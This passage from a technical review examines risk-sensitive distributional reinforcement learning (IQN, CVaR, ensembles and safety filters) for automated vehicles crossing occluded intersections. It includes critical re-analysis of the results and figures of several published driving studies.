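Sampling the levels at random adds noise. Dabney and colleagues used 32 levels per decision and, in an informal check, noticed no effect from changing that number. But in this example, even with a perfectly trained network, 32 random levels at α = 0.5 would make going look better than waiting in 36% of decisions. A car that decides every 0.3 seconds would then probably go within a second, despite its cautious setting. Evenly spaced levels remove this noise without extra computation.

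IQN does not force the return to rise with τ, so its quantiles can be in the wrong order. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) describes later networks that enforce the order. It also describes a 2025 network that learns quantiles together with expectiles, which are the counterpart of quantiles based on squared errors.

A single IQN can produce many policies, because α affects only which quantiles the software averages. With the same network and stored distributions, the car in the example goes when α = 1 and waits when α = 0.5.

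### Why training varies the risk level

The return of an action also depends on how the car drives afterwards. Suppose that after moving off, the car can either press on, with a 90% chance of a return of 0.9 and a 10% chance of −1, or stop short of the conflict zone for a certain 0.65. A policy trained on averages presses on, since its average return of 0.71 is more than 0.65, so the network stores the distribution for pressing on as the return of moving off. At α = 0.5, moving off then seems to be worth 0.52, so the car waits instead, for a return of 0.6. But if it also used α = 0.5 at the second choice, it would stop short and earn 0.65. The cautious setting makes the car wait unnecessarily, because the stored distribution assumes that the car will press on.

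Training can account for this by using CVaR to choose the next action in each target, as IQN allows. Kamran and colleagues draw α uniformly between 0 and 1 at the start of each training episode and keep it fixed until the episode ends. Each drive therefore follows one level of caution, while training as a whole covers the full range. This matters because a cautious car encounters different situations from a bold one. For instance, it spends more time at the stop line and less in narrow gaps.

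*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov, 2019) also draws α once per episode but feeds it into the network as an input. Kamran and colleagues apply α to the network's output and don't mention using it as an input. Without that input, the network has to learn an average across driving styles. If moving off leads to an override 4% of the time when the car then drives cautiously and 16% when it drives boldly, training on equal amounts of both would produce an estimate of 10%, which is too high for cautious driving and too low for bold driving. The last five observations may give some indication of how the car has been driving, which would reduce the error.

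Even with α as an input, maximizing CVaR at every step does not necessarily maximize the CVaR of the whole crossing. Dabney and colleagues left open whether this kind of risk-sensitive training converges.

### Training once and adding the risk level afterwards

A simpler approach is to train on averages and use CVaR only while driving. Bernhard, Pollok and Knoll (2019), in *Addressing Inherent Uncertainty*, tested this on simulated turns at a T-intersection. The ego vehicle started from rest, had to give way, and chose among four accelerations from −3 to 5 m/s² every 0.2 seconds. In each episode, the other drivers were either all passive and braked for the ego vehicle, or all aggressive and did not brake for it. The two types were equally likely, and the policy was not given the type.

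The reward was +100 for reaching the end of the turn, −1,000 for a collision and −5 for every step. The researchers trained a separate QR-DQN with 200 quantiles for each of four turning scenarios, always to maximize average return. They then chose a CVaR level of α = 0.7 after a rough comparison on the training scenes, and evaluated each policy on 10,000 test runs per scenario. The table compares choosing actions by average return with choosing them by CVaR, using the same networks. Crossing times cover only successful runs.

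| Scenario | Collisions, average → CVaR | Crossing time, average → CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Left turn, fewer cars | 0.61% → 0.08% | 4.76 → 4.84 s |
| Left turn, more cars | 2.06% → 1.08% | 5.34 → 5.43 s |
| Right turn | 2.90% → 1.64% | 3.57 → 3.67 s |
| Right turn into a platoon | 1.15% → 0% | 6.98 → 10.83 s |
| Mean | 1.68% → 0.70% | 5.16 → 6.19 s |

In the first three scenarios, collisions fell by about half, and the car took a tenth of a second longer. Nearly all of the delay came from the platoon, a row of closely spaced cars, where the ego vehicle waited much longer at the entrance. It is unclear whether that wait was excessive, since no faster policy in the test also avoided every collision there. The Wang transform, an alternative risk measure that reweights the whole distribution instead of cutting off the best outcomes, did worse. With it, the car never completed the platoon turn within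 the 14 seconds allowed.

In one episode that Bernhard and colleagues examined, the policy based on averages accelerated as hard as it could after 1.2 seconds, because a quick success was likely, and later collided. With CVaR, which gave more weight to the long tail of bad outcomes, the car accelerated more gently and got through.

Much of the improvement over older methods did not depend on α. A plain DQN collided in 6.98% of runs and ran out of time in another 24.75%, as would happen if it got stuck in almost every run of a single scenario. QR-DQN, choosing actions by their average return, reduced collisions to 1.68% and never ran out of time. Part of an IQN's advantage over a DQN may therefore come from better learning, so a fair test of risk sensitivity compares different values of α in the same network.

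Tang and colleagues had argued that accounting for risk only at execution would fail, because the stored returns are calculated as if the car goes back to its original policy at the next step. The earlier example of the second choice shows that this objection is sound in principle, and Bernhard and colleagues acknowledge that their decisions may be inconsistent over time. Their results suggest that the inconsistency does little harm at α = 0.7, perhaps because a car with this setting usually makes the same choice as one that maximizes the average. The results don't support the same conclusion for α = 0.1. The remaining collision rate, about one in 140 crossings, is far too high for a real car, and the system had no verification layer to catch the failures.

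### Two peaks or one bell curve

Tang and colleagues approximated the return distribution by a Gaussian, or bell curve, so their network needed to learn only a mean and a variance. CVaR then has a simple formula, which saves computation because training needs it at every update. For mean μ and standard deviation σ, the standard formula is

CVaR_α = μ − σ φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α,

where φ is the normal density and Φ⁻¹ gives the normal quantile.

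A Gaussian fits the returns from a crossing poorly. The car either gets across, with a return that varies a little with the time taken, or crashes and receives the penalty. The returns therefore form two peaks with almost nothing between them, and the average in the example, 0.71, never occurs. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation (0.57) peaks at 0.71 and assigns a 37% probability to returns above 0.9, which are impossible.

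| α | True CVaR of going | CVaR of the Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | −0.05 | −0.09 |
| 0.1 | −1 | −0.29 |

With the Gaussian, the car starts waiting at α ≈ 0.90 instead of 0.63, so it is too cautious at mild settings. At strict settings, the Gaussian underestimates how bad the worst outcomes are. Kamran and colleagues chose IQN because they expected the return distribution to have several peaks. In one of their scenes, the learned distribution for accelerating had more weight on bad returns when the other driver would not yield than when the driver slowed down. A Gaussian can still be reasonable in some cases, since Bellemare and colleagues found that learned distributions in Atari games were often close to Gaussian.

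Tang and colleagues trained on an unprotected left turn and a merge. Other drivers yielded, ignored the ego vehicle or accelerated at random. The researchers first raised the collision penalty, for example to 1,000, but the car became too cautious and often did not attempt the manoeuvre. They instead kept the penalty at 50 and varied α. After training, they made the other cars up to 15 m/s faster or the traffic denser, and ran 100 trials per setting. These are the merging results, with DDPG, a standard algorithm that maximizes the average return, for comparison.

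| Policy | Training traffic: collided / merged | Changed traffic: collided / merged |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.02 | 0% / 100% | 0–1% / 1–7% |
| α = 0.3 | 0% / 100% | 0–1% / 43–57% |
| α = 0.6 | 0% / 100% | 0–2% / 70–94% |
| α = 1 | 8% / 92% | 8–18% / 76–92% |
| DDPG | 0% / 100% | 1–5% / 95–99% |

At α = 0.02, caution did not reduce merging success in the training traffic, but the car almost never merged when the traffic changed. On the left turn, policies with α of 0.1 or less completed every trial in every setting without a collision. At α = 1, the policy should match DDPG, since both maximize the average return, but it crashed far more often than DDPG even in the training traffic. Comparing α = 0.02 with α = 1 therefore exaggerates the benefit of risk sensitivity.

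The CVaR formula printed in the paper is also wrong, because it uses α where Φ⁻¹(α) belongs. If the software made the same mistake, it subtracted 0.80 standard deviations from the mean at α = 0, falling to 0.29 at α = 1. The correct amount is 2.42 at α = 0.02 and zero at α = 1, so the α = 1 setting would not have given the average. Lower values of α would still be more cautious, but they would not correspond to real fractions of outcomes.

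The researchers also transferred the policies to CARLA, a more detailed driving simulator, without retraining. At the left turn, the policies had no collisions in 100 trials with α = 0.2, 24 with α = 0.5 and 42 with α = 1. In the original simulator, a policy with α = 0.6 had crashed in 2% of left turns. The same α can evidently produce very different crash rates in different surroundings, which makes it harder to choose a value while driving.

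### Ranking objectives instead of adding them

CVaR still works on a single reward, so the designer has to decide how much progress is worth one crash. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) rank the objectives and give each its own reward. Avoiding collisions and staying on the road come first, followed by safe clearance, lane keeping, progress and comfort. One IQN learns a separate return distribution for each objective.

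The car first compares the actions on safety and discards any that are worse than another by more than a tolerance ε. It then compares the remaining actions on the next objective in the same way. If several actions remain after the last objective, the car picks one at random. During training, the targets for lower-priority objectives also exclude actions that higher-priority ones have ruled out.

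Suppose braking never leads to a crash, holding speed does so 5% of the time and accelerating 30%, and a crash lowers the safety score by 1. With a tolerance of 0.1, braking and holding speed count as equally safe, and accelerating is ruled out. The car then holds speed because that makes more progress than braking. With no tolerance, the car would brake, and Abouelazm and colleagues warn that strict ranking can leave it standing still for a negligible gain in clearance. The tolerance thus takes over part of the collision penalty's role, because it determines how much extra risk the car accepts for progress.

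The method builds an ideal distribution from the best return that any action offers at each quantile, then scores each action by its average distance from this ideal. No action exceeds the ideal at any quantile, so an action's distance is the ideal's average return minus its own, and the difference between two actions' scores is the difference between their average returns, in normalized units. The score thus reduces each distribution to its average, although Abouelazm and colleagues present it as a way to use the full distribution without reducing it to a single statistic. In the example, the distances are 0, 0.05 and 0.30, exactly the average losses from crashes. The method therefore ranks objectives but is neutral towards risk within each one.

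The researchers tested it in CARLA at three intersections without traffic lights that the policy had not seen in training. They trained each version three times. In the densest traffic, the results were:

| Method | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| IQN with one weighted reward | 43.4% | 53.8% |
| Several IQNs with one weighted reward | 49.8% | 48.5% |
| Ranked objectives, ε = 0.4 | 45.5% | 51.2% |
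| Ranked objectives, ε = 0.2 | 63.7% | 35.3% |
| Ranked objectives compared by CVaR, ε = 0.4 | 22.4% | 73.8% |

Ranking helped considerably with the smaller tolerance and hardly at all with the larger one, so the designer has to tune the tolerance too. The version that compared actions by CVaR did worst. Abouelazm and colleagues attribute this to the loss of distributional detail, but that cannot be the reason, because the better versions compare only averages. More likely causes are that the average of a few bad outcomes is harder to estimate than the average of all outcomes, and that the same tolerance means something different on the two scales.

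Applying the ranking only at execution worked almost as well as also using it in training, with 61.2% of runs reaching the goal at ε = 0.2. So in principle, an engineer could adjust the tolerance after training, as with α. But a policy that collides in a third of its runs would need a verification layer to drive at any setting.

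## What did the combined system achieve in simulation?

In 2021, Kamran and colleagues tested an IQN combined with their verification layer at simulated junctions. The layer was meant to prevent collisions, so they mainly measured speed and comfort. They compared the IQN with a DQN, which was slow, and a rule-based driver, which was fast but jerky.

### The simulated junctions

The group used its own simulator, which generated random crossing and merging scenes. Boxes of random size and position hid parts of the crossing lanes. The simulator drew each car's desired speed from a normal distribution with a mean of 6, 9 or 12 m/s and a standard deviation of 2, 4 or 6 m/s. At the highest mean and standard deviation, about one driver in six would want to exceed 18 m/s (65 km/h). The layer's guarantee depends on no car exceeding the speed limit, so it holds only if the simulator caps these speeds.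 Kamran and colleagues do not mention a cap.

The cars followed one another according to the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead. They accelerated at up to 1 m/s², normally braked at 1.6 m/s² and could brake at 10 m/s² if necessary. Most of them ignored the ego vehicle, even when it drove into the junction, so they could hit it. The exceptions were cooperative drivers, who slowed to a stop when the ego vehicle came near. Their share was 10%, 40% or 70%. (The middle value is 30% in the results table and in one passage of Kamran's thesis, so one of the two figures is probably a slip.)

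During training, the sensor noise had a standard deviation of 1 m for distance and 2 m/s for speed, scaled by the distance to the other car. Training covered more than 1,000 scenes and 300,000 steps. With one jerk command every 0.3 seconds, that is about 25 hours of driving.

### Three drivers behind one layer

The IQN and the DQN learned from the reward described earlier, with a penalty of λ = 1 for an override. The rule-based driver, which did not learn, chose the fastest action that the layer allowed. If the layer allowed none, it chose the emergency manoeuvre with the lowest jerk.

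The IQN also used Deep Sets, a design that passes each car's data through the same small network and adds up the results. This lets the IQN handle any number of cars, and its output doesn't depend on the order in which they are listed. An ordinary network's output can change when the same cars are listed in a different order.

Kamran and colleagues tested the drivers on 30 benchmark scenarios. The distance noise had a standard deviation of 0, 1 or 2 m, and the speed noise had twice that value in m/s. They recorded the average crossing time and the interference cost, which is the sum of squared emergency jerks per crossing. The limit on the emergency jerk was 5 m/s³, so if every 0.3-second step counts once, an interference cost of 83 is equivalent to about one second of maximum emergency jerk per crossing.

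### Crossing times and interference

No collisions occurred. For the IQN, Kamran and colleagues tried ten values of α and reported results for the fastest and the most comfortable. Each table cell shows the average crossing time, then the interference cost.

| Driver | No noise, 30% cooperative | 2 m noise, 30% cooperative | 2 m noise, 70% cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQN, fastest α | 9.80 s, 25.03 | 8.80 s, 43.09 | 9.94 s, 33.25 |
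| IQN, most comfortable α | 11.73 s, 10.00 | 11.08 s, 25.50 | 12.16 s, 18.83 |
| DQN | 20.00 s, 10.79 | 21.40 s, 14.17 | 21.25 s, 20.10 |
| Rule-based | 7.69 s, 83.59 | 7.75 s, 92.29 | 7.74 s, 103.05 |

Kamran and colleagues report in their abstract 83% less interference than the rule-based driver, with a slightly longer crossing time. At its most comfortable setting, the IQN cut interference by 88%, 72% and 82% in the three configurations, but took 53%, 43% and 57% longer to cross. None of these reductions is 83%, and the increases in crossing time are not slight. At its fastest setting, the IQN took 14 to 28% longer but cut interference by only 53 to 70%.

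The other headline figure, an average of 8 seconds saved compared with the DQN, is conservative, since even the most comfortable IQN saved between 8.3 and 10.3 seconds. Kamran's thesis also understates the best results. It reports reductions of up to 50% in crossing time compared with the DQN and up to 83% in interference compared with the rule-based driver, but the largest reductions in the table are 59% and 88%.

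The DQN needed 80 to 87% less interference than the rule-based driver, about the same reduction as the IQN, but the IQN was faster. At its most comfortable setting, the IQN beat the DQN on both measures in the first and third configurations. In the second, it was 10 seconds faster but needed 80% more interference.

The rule-based driver is a weak baseline for comfort because its rule does not make it avoid situations that require an emergency manoeuvre, although it picks the gentlest one available. A lower limit on emergency jerk would also have made it slower and more comfortable, but the table includes only one limit. A fairer comparison would test the IQN at several values of α and the rule-based driver at several jerk limits.

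### Recognising a driver who gives way

To show what the IQN had learned, Kamran and colleagues picked two scenes that began almost identically. After 0.9 seconds, or three decisions, the approaching driver in one scene had slowed to let the ego vehicle through. The ego vehicle then accelerated because that action had the highest CVaR. In the other scene, the driver did not yield, and the return distribution for accelerating had a larger share of bad outcomes.

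These are two selected scenes, and the table does not show a clear benefit. When the share of cooperative drivers rose from 30% to 70%, the IQN needed about a quarter less interference but took a second longer to cross. The rule-based driver was no faster and needed 12% more interference, and the DQN needed 42% more.

One possible reason is that the layer doesn't account for yielding. A car that has stopped 2 m before the conflict zone could set off again at 1 m/s² and reach the zone in 2 seconds, so the layer may prevent the ego vehicle from crossing in front of it. A driver who stops to yield can therefore block the ego vehicle for longer than one who drives on. The differences may also be due to chance.

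### Why was the DQN so slow?

At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, which a DQN maximizes, so a perfectly trained DQN should drive much like an IQN at α = 1. That should be the fastest IQN, and in the experiment lowering α did make the IQN slower. But the DQN took twice as long as the fastest IQN, and it was slower than the IQN at every α that Kamran and colleagues plotted. The IQN's ability to weigh risk cannot explain why it was faster, because it was faster even at α = 1, where it ignores risk.

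Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, found the pattern that the theory predicts. They simulated a 12-metre truck with no verification layer crossing junctions where its view was blocked. They trained every agent five times, for 3 million steps each time, and tested it on 1,000 new episodes.

| Agent | Sparse traffic: crossing time, collisions | Dense traffic: crossing time, collisions |
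|---|---|---|
| DQN | 15.9 s, 10.7% | 31.7 s, 4.0% |
| IQN, α = 1 | 15.8 s, 10.8% | 33.0 s, 1.7% |
| IQN, α = 0.5 | 24.0 s, 0.1% | 37.0 s, 0.6% |

The DQN and the IQN at α = 1 were almost equally fast, and lowering α made the IQN slower. But in dense traffic the DQN crashed more than twice as often as the IQN, so the IQN may still have learned better.

A DQN is evidently not slow by nature. In an earlier study from the Karlsruhe group, *Risk-Aware High-level Decisions for Automated Driving at Occluded Intersections with Reinforcement Learning*, Kamran, Fernandez Lopez and colleagues (2020) trained a DQN to choose between stopping, driving at 1 m/s and driving at 5 m/s. When they shortened the sensor range to 40 m, a rule-based driver found no moving action that was guaranteed to be safe and failed, while the DQN got through every test scene. But this DQN did not have to satisfy a verification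 layer, and it received a reward for speed at every step, whereas the 2021 DQN received no reward until it reached the far side.

The simplest explanation is therefore that the 2021 DQN had not learned well. It trained for a tenth as many steps as the agents of Hoel and colleagues, and its reward made speed hard to learn. If γ was 0.99, as in the 2020 study, waiting one more step reduces the return by only 1%. For a crossing worth 0.72, that is 0.007, compared with a penalty of 1 for an override. Small errors in the network's estimates could easily make the estimated value of waiting higher than that of going, step after step. The 2020 study also found that a DQN with rewards only at the end of an episode learned less steadily than one with a reward at every step. However, that DQN became too bold, so unsteady learning does not always lead to excessive caution.

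The IQN had the same reward as the DQN and, as far as the published description shows, the same amount of training. If poor learning was the DQN's problem, the random α may have helped the IQN avoid it. The IQN drove at a different level of caution in each training episode, so it experienced both bold and hesitant approaches to similar gaps. A DQN usually explores by replacing single actions at random. When each action changes only the jerk for 0.3 seconds, a few random actions rarely add up to a sustained attempt to cross.

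*Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. In its simulated indoor drone task, the IQN trained with a random α per episode and, at its best α, reached the goal in 70% of tests, compared with 40% for a DQN. In a boat task, where the IQN always trained with α = 1, the gap was smaller, at 93% against 87% in the easiest waters and 73% against 67% in the hardest. The tasks differ in many other ways, so this is only a hint.

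A more informative comparison comes from the boat task, where Zhang and colleagues trained a second IQN with random weights on the quantiles, redrawn at each decision and gradually phased out during training. When both networks then chose actions by average return, the second succeeded in 83% of the hardest tests and the first in 73%. Varying the weight given to risk during training may therefore help even a network that ignores risk afterwards. But the results varied by 4 and 9 percentage points between test sets, so the difference is uncertain.

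Random α is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Bernhard and colleagues trained their QR-DQN without random α, and it never ran out of time, while their plain DQN did. Learning a distribution may itself help, because the network has to predict many quantiles instead of one average.

Lyle, Castro and Bellemare (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, proved that when a table or a simple linear formula stores the values, learning the distribution often produces the same averages at every step as learning the averages directly, and therefore the same policy. Any benefit must therefore come from how deep networks train. Sun, Jiang and Kong (2022), in *How Does Value Distribution in Distributional Reinforcement Learning Help Optimization?*, suggest a mechanism by showing that the loss used to learn a distribution can be smoother than the ordinary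 one, which keeps the network's updates more stable and can speed up learning. This explanation would fit both experiments, with a large gap after 300,000 steps and almost none in crossing time after 3 million.

The networks may also have differed in design. The results table in the 2021 paper lists a "Deepset-IQN" and a plain "DQN", and neither the paper nor Kamran's thesis makes clear whether the DQN also used Deep Sets. If it did not, part of the gap could come from differences in how the networks processed data about the other cars.

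The study does not separate these causes. An IQN trained with α fixed at 1 would have shown how much the random α contributed, and a DQN with the same network and ten times the training would have shown whether the original DQN was undertrained. Without such tests, the 8 to 10 seconds are evidence that this IQN drove better than this DQN, but only weak evidence that risk sensitivity was the reason.

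### How far the numbers can be trusted

The table has no error bars. If each configuration used all 30 scenarios, one extra full-strength emergency command in a single run would raise the interference cost by 5²/30 ≈ 0.83. That is more than the 0.79 by which the most comfortable IQN beat the DQN in the noiseless configuration. In the third configuration, the margin of 1.27 is equivalent to about one and a half such commands in 30 crossings. The claim that the IQN was both faster and smoother than the DQN therefore holds for speed, but the two were tied on smoothness in these configurations. If the 30 scenarios were instead divided among the configurations, the margins are even weaker evidence of a difference in smoothness.

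The differences in crossing time are much larger and appear in all three configurations. But if Kamran and colleagues tested the same trained networks in all three, a DQN from an unlucky training run would be slow in all of them. They do not report how many times they trained each policy. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how the uncertainty of a result shrinks with repeated training in *CRAX*, a set of simulated robot tasks for comparing safe learning methods. The uncertainty fell quickly up to five runs and slowly after that, and they settled on ten.

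The choice of α also favored the IQN, because Kamran and colleagues picked the best of ten values on the same scenarios they used for the results. If all ten had been equally good and their results had varied independently, the best would still have looked about 1.5 standard errors better than it was. The true bias is probably smaller, since neighbouring values of α produce similar driving. Kamran and colleagues explain that they only wanted to compare the IQN's best behaviour with the other drivers, but an engineer would have to choose α before knowing the results. The table omits the chosen values, which may differ between configurations.

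More recent studies avoid this problem by choosing settings on one set of scenes and testing on another. Zhang and colleagues did so for the parameter that controls caution in their method. Xie and Liu (2026), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving*, trained each of four methods five times to cross an intersection without traffic lights. They used 500 starting situations to choose the best version of each policy and 4,000 others to test it.

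All the results come from the same simulator that supplied the training scenes. The simulated drivers keep to their lanes and the sensor errors stay within the layer's limits, so the absence of collisions adds little evidence beyond the proof.

### Noisier sensors

In a further test, Kamran and colleagues raised the noise well above the training level. The standard deviation went from 0 to 5 m for distance and from 0 to 10 m/s for speed, in steps of 1 m and 2 m/s. (They write of five noise levels but list six.)

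At the highest level, the layer has to allow for a car being 15 m closer than measured and driving at the speed limit. In the earlier example, the sensors measure a car 40 m from the centre of the conflict zone, moving at 6 m/s. If the full noise applies at that distance, the car could be 25 m away and driving at 13.9 m/s, so it could reach the zone in about 1.7 seconds rather than the 6.3 seconds calculated from the measurements. The layer will therefore block many actions that the policy treated as safe in training.

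The IQN's interference cost rose with the noise, and lowering α reduced it. This is the study's most direct evidence that α is useful after training, because the same network needed fewer emergency manoeuvres at a more cautious setting, in conditions it had not trained for. The rule-based driver's interference cost was high at every noise level, and the DQN's was low. Kamran and colleagues conclude that the policy still drives reliably with twice the training noise. Their conclusion holds for collisions, which the layer prevents, but the ride became rougher. Between no noise and twice the training noise, the interference cost of the most comfortable IQN rose from 10.0 to 25.5, while the DQN's rose only from 10.8 to 14.2.

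A lower α does not always make a vehicle safer. In the easiest version of the boat task, the IQN that Zhang and colleagues trained only with α = 1 succeeded in 93% of tests at α = 1 but only 55% at α = 0.5. None of the failures at α = 0.5 were timeouts, so the boat hit something or left the area. Training with a random α may have made the lower settings usable for Kamran and colleagues, but they did not test an IQN trained without it.

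For noise levels above 2 m, Kamran and colleagues report the interference cost but no crossing times. The layer intervenes less when a car waits longer, as the DQN's low interference cost shows. At a noise level of 5 m, a cautious IQN may have driven more skilfully than a bold one, or it may just have waited longer at the line.

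## Who or what should choose the risk level while the car is driving?

Kamran and colleagues picked the best values of α after their tests, but a car at a junction needs a value before it acts. An engineer could fix the value permanently, the passenger could set it, a rule could lower it when the sensors get noisy or something blocks the view, or the software could adapt it on its own. Researchers have tried versions of all four approaches, mostly with simulated robots, boats and drones.

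### One level for every road

A fixed risk level is the easiest to test, because there is only one way of driving to check. In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried risk levels (α) from 0.1 to 1 at a simulated intersection without traffic lights and chose 0.25. When α was too small, the car rated normal situations as highly dangerous and froze. At α = 1, it had more safety violations.

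The best risk level may vary with the environment. Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, tried to show this in a grid world where wind could turn an agent towards lava. They computed return distributions for a light south wind, then tested eleven values of the risk level α from 0 to 1 in other winds, with 100 runs each. The best value was 0.5 in a strong south wind, 0.1 in a light north wind and 0.9 in a light east wind, and they concluded that users could not easily find the right one. But the failure rates ranged only from 22% to 33% in the north wind and from 34% to 49% in the east wind. If the runs were independent, the best and worst of eleven equally good settings would typically differ by about 14 percentage points in the north wind and 16 in the east wind by chance alone. The experiment therefore gives little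 reason to think that α mattered in those two winds.

Their experiments with simulated walking robots are better evidence. The robots' weight and foot friction changed by up to 20% from one episode to the next. Of three fixed risk levels, α = 0.25 worked best for a four-legged robot and worst for a one-legged one, while α = 0.75 did the opposite.

### Tying the level to what the car observes

A rule could lower α as sensor noise rises, as Kamran and colleagues' noise test suggests. An engineer can write down such a rule, and a regulator can read it. The case for lowering α is weaker when the car's view is blocked, because the verification layer already places a ghost vehicle in every hidden stretch of lane. Lowering α as well could make the car account for the same hazard twice.

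Roboticists have already used rules of this kind. *Robust Unmanned Surface Vehicle Navigation with Distributional Reinforcement Learning* describes a boat that adjusts its sensitivity to risk based on its distance from the nearest obstacle. In *Adaptive Risk-Tendency*, Liu, van Kampen and de Croon (2022) had a tiny drone set α from the spread of its worst predicted returns. The review *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026) reports that such a drone flies fast in the open and cautiously in clutter, and succeeds more often than drones with fixed policies.

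Zhang and colleagues tested both rules again, and neither clearly beat a well-chosen fixed risk level. In the hardest boat task, an IQN succeeded in 73% of tests with α fixed at 1, 74% with the distance rule and 65% with the drone's rule. In the drone task, the best fixed level succeeded in 70%, the drone's rule in 69% and the distance rule in 63%. However, Zhang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and they picked the drone's best fixed level from its results, which biases that comparison in its favour.

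A rule can also leave α alone and change something else. *When to Probe and When to Act* (2026) keeps the CVaR level fixed and raises the safety margin when the car's beliefs about the situation are unclear. The required margin is

h_safe + κ (1/β − 1),

where β measures how clear the beliefs are. With a basic margin of 2 m and κ = 1 m, chosen here for illustration, the car needs 2 m when β = 1, 3 m when β = 0.5 and 5 m when β = 0.25. It can therefore start by probing cautiously and speed up once the other driver's intention is clear.

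Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, instead use observed conditions to decide how far a safety shield may override the policy. Their risk score combines three warning signs: steering that departs from the plan, a short time to collision, and unusual lidar readings. Each sign i has a strength rᵢ between 0 and 1 and a weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1:

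risk = 1 − (1 − w₁r₁)(1 − w₂r₂)(1 − w₃r₃).

They say this formula lets a single strong warning raise the alarm. With equal weights, though, one warning at full strength scores only 0.33, and all three together score 0.70. The threshold therefore determines whether an imminent collision triggers the shield.

When the score is high, the car executes a weighted average of the policy's action and the shield's. This could be dangerous at the junction with 36 m of visible lane, where braking and accelerating were safe but holding speed was not. If the policy's action is to accelerate at 1.5 m/s² and the shield's is to brake at 1.5 m/s², weighting them equally makes the car hold its speed.

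### Telling a risky scene from an unfamiliar one

A low α helps when the network knows that an action sometimes ends badly. It does not help when the network has never learned about the danger. To detect that, researchers train several networks on different random samples of the same experience. Where data were plentiful the networks should agree, and where data were scarce they tend not to. The spread of returns within each network estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement between networks estimates epistemic uncertainty:

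total variance = average variance within a network + variance of the networks' averages.

Suppose five networks evaluate the choice to go at the van, which returns 0.9 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. In a familiar scene, all five estimate a 10% chance of failure. In an unfamiliar scene, four estimate a zero chance and one estimates 50%. The average chance of failure is 10% in both scenes, so the average return is 0.71 in both.

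| | Familiar scene | Unfamiliar scene |
|---|---|---|
| Variance within networks (aleatoric) | 0.325 | 0.181 |
| Variance between networks (epistemic) | 0 | 0.144 |
| Total variance | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Average CVaR at α = 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Average CVaR at α = 0.1 | −1 | 0.52 |

Lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 makes going look much worse in the familiar scene but changes nothing in the unfamiliar one, because four of the five distributions there contain no failures for a lower α to weight more heavily. If all five networks had missed the danger, the estimated value of going would be 0.9 at every α. An unfamiliar scene therefore needs a fallback that does not rely on the estimated returns.

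Hoel and colleagues built such a system by training an ensemble of IQNs, called Ensemble Quantile Networks. The truck uses α to weigh known risks and switches to a backup policy when the networks' estimates differ by more than a set limit. In familiar traffic, a lower α gave fewer collisions and slower crossings, as with a single IQN. When the researchers made the crossing traffic faster than any in training, the differences between estimates revealed the unfamiliar situations, so the truck could avoid acting on unfounded estimates. Their earlier highway study, *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, used an ensemble in the same way, and the ensemble also drove better than an ordinary DQN in familiar traffic.

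The fallback has to work well. Li and colleagues tested Recovery RL, which hands control to a second learned policy when the estimated risk passes a threshold. In their standard test, 42% of its runs ended with the car stuck and another 15% ended in a violation. A fail-safe manoeuvre that the verification layer has already checked is a better candidate, provided the car detects the unfamiliar scene before entering the conflict zone.

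Schubert and colleagues took the other route and lowered α itself in unfamiliar states. Their method trains one network to imitate a second, random one. The imitation error u is small in states that the robot has often visited and large in new ones. The method divides u by its running average and sets

α = e^(−u).

A state with average error gets α = 0.37, one with a tenth of the average gets 0.90, and one with three times the average gets 0.05. The four-legged robot ended training with a return at least 14% higher than with no risk adjustment or any of the three fixed levels. For the one-legged robot, the best fixed level did about as well as the adaptive one. The method may work because these robots fall often enough in training for their return distributions to include falls. If a car has never met a wrong-way driver, its return distribution won't include the outcomes of meeting one.

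### When confidence loosens the safety constraint

Two related systems from a group at Tongji University, both for intersections without traffic lights, adjust the safety controller, but α stays fixed while the car drives. *Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presented the first system, and Li and colleagues presented its successor in 2026.

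The first step is to estimate the return distribution of each action with an ensemble of networks called critics. The 2026 system has five critics, each using 32 quantiles to represent the distribution. Each critic also contains a second network with fixed random weights. During training, the adjustable part of the critic learns to compensate for this random network in familiar situations. In unfamiliar situations it hasn't learned to do so, and the critics' estimates differ because their random networks differ.

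Next, training adjusts the policy to choose the steering and acceleration with the highest average CVaR across the critics. The system then measures how much the critics' CVaRs for the chosen action differ and how widely each critic's predicted returns spread, and combines these two kinds of uncertainty into one number, σ.

Finally, a safety filter makes the smallest change to the action that satisfies a distance constraint. Let d be the distance to another car, D the required separation and h = d² − D². In simplified form, the constraint is

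h(next step) ≥ 0.9 h(now) − δ,

where δ is the slack. Suppose that d = 10 m and D = 5 m, so h = 75. With no slack, h may fall to 67.5, which means that the gap may shrink to 9.62 m in the next tenth of a second, a closing speed of 3.8 m/s. With δ = 1 the limit is 4.3 m/s, and with δ = −1 it is 3.3 m/s. The 2026 system lowers δ as σ rises, and lowers it twice as steeply once σ is extremely high. A further network corrects for errors in the predicted distance.

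In the 2025 system, the constraint tightens as uncertainty grows, but the car bypasses the filter and executes the policy's original action if enough critics rate that action at least as highly as the filtered one. The percentage of critics that do so must exceed the percentile of the current uncertainty. For example, more than 70% of the critics are needed at the 70th percentile, while one in five is enough at the 10th.

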